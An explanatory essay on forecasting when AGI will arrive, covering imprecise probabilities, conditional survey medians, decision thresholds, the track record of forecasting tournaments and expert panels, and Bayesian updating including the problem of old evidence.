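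Cleo may also be unable to learn. If her committee includes every possible weighting of the two models, news that favors the 35% model by 4 to 1 changes nearly every member's opinion, but the range still runs from 5% to 35% because the members who were certain of one model stay certain of it. *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability* describes this problem, known as inertia, and argues that it is only one part of a much wider conflict between representing ambiguity faithfully and deciding well. Cleo can avoid inertia by leaving out the extreme members. If she allows only weights from 10% to 90% on the 35% model, the news moves her range from 8–32% to about 14–34%, but she then has to explain why she chose those limits.

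Imprecise credences would also make forecasts harder to reward. *Scoring Imprecise Credences* (Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler, 2016) uses a theorem that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities. An organizer therefore can't design a payment under which forecasters always do best by reporting exactly the range they believe.

For a deadline question, an exact number with its resilience is more useful than a range, because other people can score it, combine it with other forecasts and use it in calculations. Ben can still convey most of what Cleo's range does by describing his two models and the weight he gives to each. Ranges are easier to defend as descriptions of forecasters' psychology, since no human forecaster's state of mind really differs between 20% and 20.1%.

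### A group's average can hide disagreement

Readers can mistake a range around a group's average for a range like Cleo's. Grace and colleagues plotted the average HLMI forecasts from their 2022 and 2023 surveys with 95% confidence intervals. The 2023 interval is narrower, but they warned that this is because the second survey was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged. Individual forecasts still varied widely.

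A confidence interval of this kind shows how much the average might have differed if the team had surveyed other researchers from the same population. Quadrupling the number of respondents roughly halves its width, even if they disagree as much as before. Suppose half of 1,700 respondents give HLMI by some date a 5% chance and the other half give it 75%. The average is 40%, and the confidence interval extends less than two percentage points on either side, although no respondent gave a probability near 40%.

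If all 1,700 people answer 20%, the interval has no width, but each of them is still quite unsure whether HLMI will arrive. Their agreement is also weak evidence of resilience, since they may all be relying on one model that next year's news could overturn.

When well-informed people disagree, each has a reason to expect their own credence to change. Sarma and colleagues note that even coworkers with similar backgrounds and access to the same data often disagree widely about when AGI will arrive. A forecaster at 20% who learns that an equally careful colleague is at 45% doesn't have to adopt that figure, but it would be strange to keep treating 20% as highly resilient without finding out why they differ.

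### Conditions behind the headline

In the Forecasting Research Institute's spring 2026 survey, the heading above the AGI results gave 2050 as the experts' median date. A quick reader could miss that this date assumes AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert thought that 80% likely, so the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is only about 40%, as calculated earlier.

The panel gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, so the overall chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 50% / 80%, or 62.5%. The panel's conditional forecast reaches 50% in 2050 and 75% in 2065, so it reaches 62.5% about halfway between, around 2057. The condition therefore makes the headline date about seven years earlier. The effect is larger for someone less sure that AGI will come. With the same conditional dates but a 60% chance of AGI before 2100, the overall chance wouldn't reach 50% until after 2065. With a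 40% chance, it wouldn't reach 50% this century. The median superforecaster on the panel also gave 80%, with a conditional median of 2047, which makes the overall chance about 40% by 2047.

These conversions are approximate because they multiply group medians. Suppose three panelists put the probability of AGI before 2100 at 50%, 80% and 95%, and their conditional probabilities for 2050 are 30%, 50% and 70%. The product of the medians is 40%, but the median of their overall probabilities can be as low as 25% or as high as 47.5%, depending on who gave which answers. The institute has each person's answers, so it could calculate each panelist's overall probability and then take the median.

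Other forecasts include conditions that are easier to overlook. In 2022, Samotsvety put the chance of transformative AI by 2100 at 81%, "barring" an earlier catastrophe. It put the chance of AGI by 2100 at 73% without that condition. If the group treated transformative AI and AGI as the same event, a 10% chance of an earlier catastrophe preventing it would explain the difference, since 0.9 × 81% is about 73%.

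### From a credence to a decision

Suppose a foundation can spend $10 million on a project that will be worth $40 million if AGI arrives by 2043 and nothing otherwise. The project's action threshold is 10/40, or 25%, because the expected benefit exceeds the cost only if the foundation's credence in AGI by 2043 is higher than that. At 20% the expected benefit is $8 million, so both Ana and Ben would turn the project down. They would also turn it down at 12%, so this decision doesn't depend on which of the two figures is right. A project with the same benefit that cost $1 million would have a threshold of 2.5%. Open Philanthropy's judges, whose credences ran from about 10% to about 45%, should all approve the $1 million project, but they would disagree about the $10 million one.

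People who accept the same probability can also have different thresholds because they value the outcomes differently. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a government official and a venture capitalist, who may differ in how they weigh security risks against the benefits of innovation.

Resilience affects whether the foundation should pay for more research before deciding, but makes no difference if it has to choose today. Suppose a study will favor one of Ben's models over the other by 4 to 1, and he thinks either result is equally likely. If the study takes him to 11%, he still rejects the $10 million project and gains nothing. If it takes him to 29%, he accepts the project, whose expected benefit is now $11.6 million, for a net gain of $1.6 million. Before he sees the result, the study is therefore worth half of $1.6 million to him, or $800,000, which economists call the value of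 information. The study is worth nothing to Ana because neither result would change her decision. Two people who state the same 20% can therefore reasonably disagree about how much to spend on forecasting AGI.

So far the calculation has assumed that the project doesn't affect when AGI arrives. In a report from RAND, an American research organization, Sarma and colleagues complain that a bare 20% reveals little about whether a particular action would change the probability. A government considering limits on AI chips needs at least two probabilities of AGI by 2043, one with the limits and one without. They recommend that forecasters give conditional probabilities like these, because officials have often ignored forecasts with no clear link to their decisions.

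They also recommend that planners stop debating exact probabilities and treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan even if they think it unlikely, because it would be so serious. Agencies should likewise plan for AGI arriving soon, for AGI arriving decades later, and for progress that depends on quite different technology. They should prioritize measures that help in every scenario, such as hiring technical experts and building the capacity to test AI systems. Sarma and colleagues rate signals by robustness, which means how consistent and independent a signal is, not how accurately it predicts AGI. They rate predictions of specific dates low, and trends in computing power and investment high.

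The timing of other measures would depend on their purpose. Security rules would be based on what AI systems have been shown to do and on the earlier of the plausible dates. Labor policy could wait for visible effects on jobs if governments had already built the means to respond. Planners would reconsider their assumptions if, for example, AI systems completed software projects lasting several weeks on their own, or substantially automated more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues advise against attaching automatic responses to such events. They note that AI has already passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable, and that none of them alone led to a dramatic change in policy.

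There are arguments for and against planning mainly for early AGI. If it arrives in the early 2030s and nobody is ready, the harm could be severe, whereas preparing too soon may only mean building useful institutions early. But preparation also takes money from present problems, and badly designed rules can entrench the largest companies and discourage research in ways nobody can measure. The argument from catastrophe, taken to extremes, could also justify almost any amount of precaution.

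Planning with scenarios still requires probabilities, because planners have to decide which scenarios are plausible enough to include and how to divide a limited budget between them. Even the preference for measures that help in every scenario depends on a probability. Suppose the foundation could spend its $10 million either on the project, which is worth $40 million if AGI arrives by 2043 and nothing otherwise, or on a general program that is worth $12 million whenever AGI arrives. The project is better if the credence in AGI by 2043 is above 12/40, or 30%, so moving from 20% to 35% would change the choice. Planners who stop stating probabilities also lose a way of discovering that their judgment was poor, because they have no estimates to compare with what happens.

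RAND's approach works best when every credible estimate is on the same side of the threshold. If a measure is worth taking at any probability above 3%, people who estimate 10% and people who estimate 45% can agree to take it without settling who is right. If the threshold is 25%, they have to argue about the probability.

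## How accurate have these forecasters been so far?

Nobody can score forecasts of AGI by 2043 or 2070 yet. But earlier researchers predicted dates for human-level AI, and many of those dates have passed. Today's forecasters have also answered dozens of shorter-term questions whose outcomes are now known.

### The older record

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. His prediction, which was close to the modern definition of AGI, was wrong. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). More than a third gave a date 15 to 25 years away. Experts gave much the same dates as non-experts, and recent predictions resembled older ones that had already failed.

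The Future Fund's 20-year horizon falls in the same range, but Beckstead gave AGI only a 20% chance of arriving within it. Most people in the collection just named a date. A missed date counts heavily against a forecaster who was sure of it, but hardly at all against one who gave it a 20% chance. The old failures are therefore a better argument against confident forecasts than against early dates.

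### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the source of the superforecasters' 13% for AGI by 2070, also included questions with much nearer deadlines. In the tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts worked through four stages of forecasting and discussion, according to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. The organizers rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

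By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities participants had assigned to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI. Domain experts are participants who were answering questions in their own field.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
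| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

AI systems reached the Olympiad's gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%, for Brier penalties of 0.95 and 0.84 respectively. A forecast of 50% would have received a penalty of 0.25.

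The experts gave each of the four results two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. The results probably had one main cause, that language models improved faster than almost anyone expected, so together they are only slightly stronger evidence than one result alone that the experts understood AI better. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence if the results were independent.

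The experts may also be ahead simply because specialists expect more of their own field's technology than outsiders do, which improves their accuracy only when the field does surprisingly well. On climate technology, both groups expected too much, and the domain experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

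Over all 38 questions, superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate. Both did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored about as well as a participant at the 3rd percentile of the tournament. But the typical participant didn't beat either of two simple methods, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts greatly improved accuracy, but not enough to beat extending the trend.

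The simple rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. AGI would be a break with the past, so a rule that assumes no change would score well every year until AGI arrived, when it would be wrong.

The organizers had hoped to use short-term accuracy to judge whose long-term forecasts to trust, but its correlations with estimates of long-term risks were all close to zero. Those risks include extinction and other catastrophes, so the result doesn't directly concern dates for AGI. The test is also weak, since most of each participant's score came from topics other than AI. Still, the result doesn't support the common practice of preferring one group's AGI forecast because the group has a good record on elections and wars.

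### A survey of people who expected fast progress

The tournament's participants were mostly sceptical about rapid AI progress. A survey by the website AI Digest, which asked for forecasts of the state of AI at the end of 2025, drew a much less sceptical group. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the 421 respondents came mainly through social media and a newsletter, and half expected HLMI by 2030. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less.

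| Question | Latest value when the survey opened | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning problems; 1 is a human expert's level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
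| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts for benchmarks were roughly right, with one overestimate and two clear underestimates. The forecast for FrontierMath was nearly perfect, but this was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI presented its o3 model, which raised the record score from 2% to about 25%. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result among people who answered before the presentation and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards.

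The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, even though the respondents expected more from AI than nearly anyone else. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure, but that doesn't fully explain the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold from the true starting figure of about $6.4 billion. Tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

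Respondents did no better than guessing on three questions about whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers. They gave a 60% chance of a higher rating for computer security, 65% for autonomous behaviour and 30% for biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Their average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.26, compared with 0.25 for answering 50% every time.

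Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the result. On average across the five benchmarks, revenue and public concern, 77% of the ranges contained the result, which suggests good calibration. For revenue, only 58% did. But there were only seven outcomes, so one more surprise like revenue would have changed the average noticeably.

Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 were slightly less accurate on the benchmarks than those who expected it later, but the difference could easily be chance. Epoch AI suggests an explanation, which is that people who agree about next year's scores can still disagree about what the scores mean. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, differ by decades on when AGI will arrive, partly because Erdil thinks benchmarks are weaker evidence of how close it is.

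The benchmark forecasts were about right, but that accuracy doesn't support 2030, the respondents' median date for human-level AI, any more than it supports later dates, because the people who gave later dates were just as accurate. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* describes the conclusion that the world is on track for human-level AI in 2030 as a naive reading of the results. On the same page, the project invited forecasts for a second round, which closed on January 25, 2026. That round covered benchmark scores, revenue and public opinion in 2026, so its organizers can't grade it until the year is over.

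### A Millennium Prize problem

In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially assist in solving, a Millennium Prize problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for each of these seven mathematics problems, and mathematicians had solved only one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave 10% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 60% by the end of 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 30% or less, and a tenth gave 10% or less.

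Fourteen months later, on November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. The proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Two organizations that develop Lean and its library of mathematics endorsed the proof the next day, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Alpöge guided the search and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

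Whether the panel's question has been settled depends on its fine print. Murphy and colleagues give the full resolution criterion, which has two parts:

1. The Clay Mathematics Institute credibly reports that a solution has been found, either by AI or by people who testify to substantial help from AI.
2. Most of a panel of five mathematicians agree that the AI-assisted part is original and important, and that people probably couldn't have produced it without AI.

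The criterion doesn't mention payment of the prize. The Clay Mathematics Institute discussed the proof on December 4 in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic but withholds $1 million* (2026), the Clay institute won't pay until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it, because a computer check alone doesn't satisfy its rules. The Forecasting Research Institute could treat a statement like this as a report that a solution exists, or wait for the award.

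Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who explained his reasoning in an interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, had assumed that the prize had to be awarded. The prize rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance, so he gave only 2% for 2027. He gave 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040, well above the panel's medians. His 2% was a clever reading of the rules if the institute waits for the award, but it could turn out to be far too low if the institute accepts an earlier statement. Either way, the experts who gave 30% or less for 2040 now look badly wrong.

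Some forecasters who gave low probabilities pointed out that only one of the seven problems had been solved in 25 years. Others argued that current AI could apply known techniques but couldn't do creative mathematics. One cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from saying anything serious about these problems. Those who gave high probabilities often relied on a statement by Google DeepMind's head that the company might be within 18 months of a solution, apparently to the Navier–Stokes problem on fluid flow. They were right that one of the seven would be solved soon, though the Riemann proof came from a different company.

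A similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024), remains open despite the proof. It requires an AI system "operating independently" and publication in a peer-reviewed journal. Alpöge's guidance probably disqualifies his proof. The question's 17 forecasters had a median date of December 2035.

### Coding tests and the length of tasks

The panel also underestimated progress in programming. In late 2025 the median expert thought the best AI would solve 14% of the hard problems on a test called LiveCodeBench Pro in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years ahead of the median forecast.

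A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 hard problems, so 14% is about two problems and 33% is five. Earlier models had together already solved three of them, though no single model had solved more than one. The forecast was still too low, but the five-year error was only three problems.

METR, an organization that tests AI systems, uses a broader measure: how long a human expert would need for the longest software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. In a survey in April and May 2026, when the record for 80% success was 1.5 hours, the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. That result was about 20 minutes short of both forecasts, with more than seven months of the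 year left.

The panel's longer-term forecasts may prove less accurate. The median expert expected AI to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster by 2028. From 2019 to 2025, METR's measure for 50% success doubled a little less than twice a year. If the 80% measure grows at that pace from 3 hours and 6 minutes, it will pass eight hours in early 2027.

Some forecasters who expected fast progress were also surprised. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast in January 2026 that METR's measure for 50% success would rise from about five hours to 24 by the end of the year. She had deliberately gone above the long-run trend, which pointed to a little under 20 hours, but about a month later she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) also says that AI had progressed faster at coding over the previous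 three to five months than the project's staff expected. In the 2025 survey, some of the same staff had instead overestimated scores on SWE-bench and RE-Bench.

### Driverless taxis and house wiring

Forecasts about the physical world have gone differently. In mid-2025, the panel's median expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland, who thought regulation and manufacturing would slow their rollout, said 2.2%. Murphy and colleagues estimated that the share was about 0.27% when they asked the question, based on Waymo providing 250,000 of some 95 million weekly rides.

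Fortune reported that Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week by November 2026. If the total hasn't changed much, that is about 0.5% of it. Other companies add some rides, but the share would still have to grow roughly fourteenfold to reach the experts' median, and quadruple to reach even Mayland's lower figure.

The 2023 survey of AI researchers contains both kinds of forecast. Grace and colleagues asked when each of 39 tasks would be feasible, meaning that a leading lab could get AI to do the task within a year if the lab chose to. In the combined forecasts, all but six tasks had at least a 50% chance of being feasible by 2033, so it is too early to grade most of them. Respondents put four tasks so far in the future that the team plotted them on a separate scale running past 2100: solving a Millennium Prize problem, proving publishable theorems, writing a machine learning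 paper and installing the wiring in a house.

A researcher and an AI system have now done the first together, far ahead of the forecast. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a robot that can wire a house. An electrician has to crawl through unfamiliar spaces and handle cable, which AI developers can't practise millions of times on a computer, as they can with mathematics.

### From benchmark scores to AGI

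Even if forecasters' dates for mathematics and coding were years too late, their dates for AGI may not be too late by a similar amount. Most definitions of AGI require AI to do nearly all valuable work, so the date depends on the last kinds of work to be automated. Suppose there are 100 kinds of work, and AI masters 80 of them ten years sooner than expected but the other 20 on schedule. Most forecasts about single kinds of work would then be badly wrong, but a forecast for AGI that requires 95 of the 100 could still be right. AGI could come earlier than forecast, however, if AI that has mastered the first 80 speeds up progress on the rest. Sanders and his critics disagreed about this effect of automated research.

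Benchmarks also cover only part of any job. Epoch AI notes that the problems in RE-Bench are tidy and give quick feedback, whereas real AI research involves millions of lines of code and many tasks running in parallel. A model can therefore beat human experts on the test without being able to replace them. A record score also usually counts regardless of cost, while AGI has to be affordable.

Revenue is harder to dismiss, since customers pay only for what they find useful, and it grew faster than people who predicted early AGI had expected. It is strong evidence that AI is already useful. But $30.4 billion in revenue is at most about a thousandth of what the world's employers pay their workers each year, so it is weak evidence about how soon AI could do nearly everything.

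Learning that a forecaster's reason was wrong can be more informative than learning that their number was wrong. An expert who gave AGI a low probability by 2043 because AI couldn't do creative mathematics should now raise the estimate, by an amount that depends on how much it rested on that reason. An expert who gave the same probability because robots and factories take decades to build has little reason to change it. The record so far supports the second expert's reasoning better, because the clearest overestimates concern hydrogen plants, carbon capture and driverless taxis, all of which somebody has to build, pay for and get permission to run. The underestimates of AI progress are therefore stronger evidence against late dates for AGI that works only on a computer, as in the 2026 panel's definition, than against late dates for AGI that must also do physical work.

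More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Domain experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. If he has affirmed it, that would count strongly in the experts' favour, but if he hasn't, that would do little to settle the dispute because both groups consider that the likelier outcome.

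## How far should a new argument move the number?

Experts should change a forecast when they find that a reason behind it was wrong or hear a good new argument. Bayes' rule gives the size of the change once they have judged how strong the evidence is. Judging that strength is fairly straightforward for observations, such as a new test score, but much harder for arguments, which the two prize contests mainly asked for.

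### How strong did a winning argument have to be?

Write H for "AGI exists by January 1, 2043" and E for a new piece of evidence. Bayes' rule gives the credence in H after learning E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

The same rule applies to the negation of H:

P(not H given E) = P(E given not H) × P(not H) / P(E).

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(E), which is usually hard to estimate, and leaves

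new odds = old odds × P(E given H) / P(E given not H).

The last fraction, the Bayes factor, is how many times more probable the evidence is if AGI arrives by 2043 than if it doesn't. Suppose a company shows that it can build a chip factory in two years instead of four. A forecaster might think this news is 30% likely if AGI arrives by 2043 and 15% likely if it doesn't, which gives a factor of 2. If the forecaster's initial probability of AGI by 2043 was 20%, or odds of 0.25, the odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%.

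The rule also shows how strong the evidence had to be to win each of the Future Fund's large prizes for the 2043 question.

| Beckstead moves from 20% to | New odds | Bayes factor needed | Prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 0.82 | 3.3 in favor | $500,000 |
| 75% | 3 | 12 in favor | $1.5 million |
| 10% | 0.11 | 2.25 against | $500,000 |
| 3% | 0.03 | about 8 against | $1.5 million |

Skeptics of early AGI therefore needed somewhat weaker evidence than believers to win the same money. None of these factors is very large. Two independent pieces of evidence, each with a factor of 2, would have raised Beckstead's estimate to 50%, past the first upper threshold.

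Evidence of the same strength changes people's probabilities by different amounts, depending on where they start. An argument that multiplies the odds by 3.3 would take an Open Philanthropy judge from 10% to 27%, a colleague from 45% to 73%, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders from 0.4% to 1.3%. Raising the judge from 10% to the colleague's original 45% would take a factor of 7.4.

### Expected changes cancel out

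Before seeing a piece of evidence, a coherent forecaster can't expect it to raise or lower their credence on average. The proof takes one line:

P(E) × P(H given E) + P(not E) × P(H given not E) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E) = P(H).

The left side is the average of the two credences the forecaster might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, and the right side is the present credence. The same proof works for any number of possible results. So if a judge whose credence is 20% sees a 30% chance that the next essay will raise it to 45%, she must expect it to fall to about 9% otherwise.

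The rule requires the average expected change to be zero, but people can still predict which way their estimate will probably move. *Predictable updating about AI risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) gives the example of someone who is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open the newspaper. This person will almost certainly become more confident, but only by one point, and there is a 1% chance of a fall of 99 points. A contest judge can even be certain of a large change. A judge at 20% can coherently be sure of ending at either 10% or 45%, as long as they think there is about a 71% chance of ending at 10% and a 29% chance of ending at 45%.

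The rule also limits the chance of ever reaching a given figure, however many essays the judge reads. Suppose she starts at 20%, stops reading as soon as she reaches 45%, and has a chance q of getting there. Her final credence must average 20%. It is at least 45% with probability q and at least zero otherwise, so q × 45% can't exceed 20%, and q is at most 44%. For 75%, the limit is 20/75, or 27%. In general, as Carlsmith puts it, nobody should think there is more than a 1/x chance that their credence will ever grow x-fold.

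She could reach these limits only if her credence fell to zero whenever she wasn't persuaded. If it would fall to 10% on average instead, her chance of reaching 45% is 29%, and her chance of reaching 75% is 15%. Falls are less restricted, and the chance she gives to dropping to 10% at some point can be as high as 89%, because her credence that AGI won't arrive by 2043 only has to rise from 80% to 90%.

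A very low credence implies high confidence that one will never come to hold a much higher one. Someone who gives AGI by 2043 a probability of 0.4% must see at most a 2% chance of ever agreeing with Beckstead's 20%. Frequent swings are also suspicious. A reader of Carlsmith's essay considered a person who moves from 20% to 30% and back ten times. Each rise can be at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths likely, so the person should have given the whole sequence at most a 0.5% chance beforehand.

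In practice, many people's estimates swing like this. The researcher Katja Grace suggested to Carlsmith that people may be able to hold only part of the evidence in mind at once, and that different parts come to mind on different days. If so, an average of a forecaster's answers over several weeks is probably better than today's answer.

### Moving now instead of later

Carlsmith wrote his essay about the risk of catastrophe because he had noticed people becoming much more worried each time a company released a better AI model, even when they had expected the improvement. In one of his examples, a person is 80% sure that GPT-6, then a future model, will be "scary smart", and would put the risk of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. To be consistent, their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. If they say 10% today and move to 50% when the model turns out as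 expected, one of the two estimates was a mistake.

He thought he had made this mistake himself. Dividing his report's 5% for catastrophe by its 65% for APS systems being feasible gives a risk of only about 8% if they are feasible. When he imagined facing machines that outdid people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more worried than that. He raised his estimate soon afterwards, but wasn't sure he had learned anything new in between.

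The same reasoning applies to dates. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance but says she would go to 50% if a leading scientific journal published a serious case for it. If she thinks there is a 60% chance that one will do so within five years, her credence should already be at least 30%.

This holds only if she expects her later opinion to be better informed. Carlsmith's counterexample is a person afraid of flying who knows that a crash will seem much more likely once the plane is in the air. That is no reason to raise the estimate on the ground. Likewise, someone who expects to come back convinced from a month among AI enthusiasts may have learned more about social pressure than about AI. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self more, since he will have seen more of what happened by then.

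Some predictable changes in an estimate are legitimate. He describes a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead. There is a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill the passengers, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign one mile down will say so. The passengers should be 80% confident that they will see no sign and raise their estimate of the risk to 10%, although they also expect to survive.

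A forecast of AGI can have the same structure. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI will keep improving quickly until 2030. She gives AGI by 2043 a 30% chance if it does and a 5% chance if it doesn't, which makes 20% overall. Her estimate will probably rise to 30% by 2030, but she has no reason to raise it now, because the risk of a slowdown accounts for the difference. If fast progress until 2030 raises her estimate to 60% instead, she has either learned something else or misjudged what fast progress would mean.

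Carlsmith warns against using any of this to defend an old number. People who give quick estimates haven't worked out how they would respond to every possible future discovery. Someone at 0.4% should be very unlikely to meet good reasons for 20%. If they do, that is mostly evidence that 0.4% was wrong, and Carlsmith thinks it is best to just admit the mistake.

### Why arguments are harder than observations

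Bayes' rule is easy to apply to a new observation, such as news about a chip factory. But an essay may contain few facts that its readers didn't already know. In much of their ten-step calculation, for example, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders work out what familiar facts about chips, robots and wars imply for 2043.

In standard probability theory, an essay that only reasons from known facts has a Bayes factor of 1 for an ideal reasoner, however good the essay is. Such a reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion those facts support. The theory requires a coherent person to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth, because someone who bets against one will lose whatever happens. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with the 87,653rd digit of π. If that digit is a 7, this follows from arithmetic, so a perfectly coherent person must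 be as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2.

Real people learn by thinking, and needing to do so isn't irrational. Garber (1983), in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, says that not knowing the smallest prime number above a million is no more irrational than not knowing how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

The philosopher Clark Glymour showed in 1980 that the difficulty also affects ordinary science. In 1915 Einstein argued for his new theory of gravity by showing that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. Let T be the theory and E the fact about Mercury. Everyone was already certain of E, so P(E) = 1 and P(E given T) = 1. Bayes' rule then gives

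P(T given E) = 1 × P(T) / 1 = P(T).

In standard Bayesian updating, evidence that is already known with certainty can't raise the probability of a theory, even if it is some of the best evidence for that theory. This is called the problem of old evidence. It matters for AGI forecasts because most of the evidence that forecasters argue about, such as decades of data on chip prices, is old.

### Accounts of learning by thinking

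The LessWrong forum post *problem of old evidence* describes the usual Bayesian reply, which is to pretend that every hypothesis was there from the start and judge each one on all the evidence. A forecaster who hears of a new model of AI progress would ask how much weight it deserved before anyone had seen the data, and then how well it predicts those data. Jefferys, in *Bayesians Can Learn from Old Data*, goes further and argues that Glymour made an elementary error.

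Garber accepts that something like this can explain why Mercury's orbit is still good evidence for Einstein's theory today. But it doesn't explain why Einstein's confidence rose in 1915, because it only describes what he would have believed if he hadn't known the facts. Garber's explanation is that Einstein learned that his theory implied the known fact. A theory therefore gains no extra support from a fact that its author designed it to fit. Someone who adjusts a model of AI progress until it matches past chip prices can't then cite the match as support.

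The statistician I. J. Good had suggested letting probabilities change through thought alone. Coherence then becomes a goal that people approach as they reason, rather than a condition they must meet at every moment. Garber raises three objections to this:

1. It doesn't determine the new credence. Suppose someone gives a theory 40%, and gives 30% to the theory and a certain fact both being true. On learning that the theory implies the fact, the person has to make the two figures equal, but could do so at 30%, 40% or 50%.
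2. It uses one rule for learning from observation and another for learning from logic.
3. It fails in Einstein's case. If the fact is already certain, the two figures are already equal and nothing has to change.

Garber instead treats "the theory implies the fact" as a statement that a person can be unsure about. He thinks of Bayesian methods as a pocket calculator for one problem at a time, not as a robot that knows all of logic. He needs to assume only that if the theory is true and implies the fact, then the fact is true. In his numerical example, the fact is certain and the other probabilities are as follows.

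| | The theory implies the fact | It doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| The theory is true | 30% | 10% |
| The theory is false | 10% | 50% |

The theory starts with a probability of 40%. A person who then works out that the theory implies the fact can ignore the last column, and the theory's probability rises to 30/(30 + 10), or 75%.

A forecaster can treat a calculation about AGI in the same way. Suppose nobody has yet worked out whether continuing present trends in chips and algorithms would make AI cheap enough to replace most workers by 2043. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2043 a 20% chance thinks the calculation has a 60% chance of giving "yes" if AGI will arrive by then, and a 15% chance if it won't. A "yes" has a Bayes factor of 4 and would raise her credence to 50%. A "no" would lower it to about 10.5%. She gives "yes" a 24% chance overall, so her expected credence after the calculation is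 still 20%.

Garber proves that discovering such a link can raise a person's credence without making them incoherent. He doesn't show how much it should raise it, because that depends on the person's prior probabilities, and few people have any before they hear the argument. Glymour agrees that discovering the link is what matters, but thinks the interesting question is which links make evidence relevant to a theory, and that degrees of belief are a side issue. That may be right for the philosophy of science, but a foundation deciding how to spend its money can't easily avoid degrees of belief.

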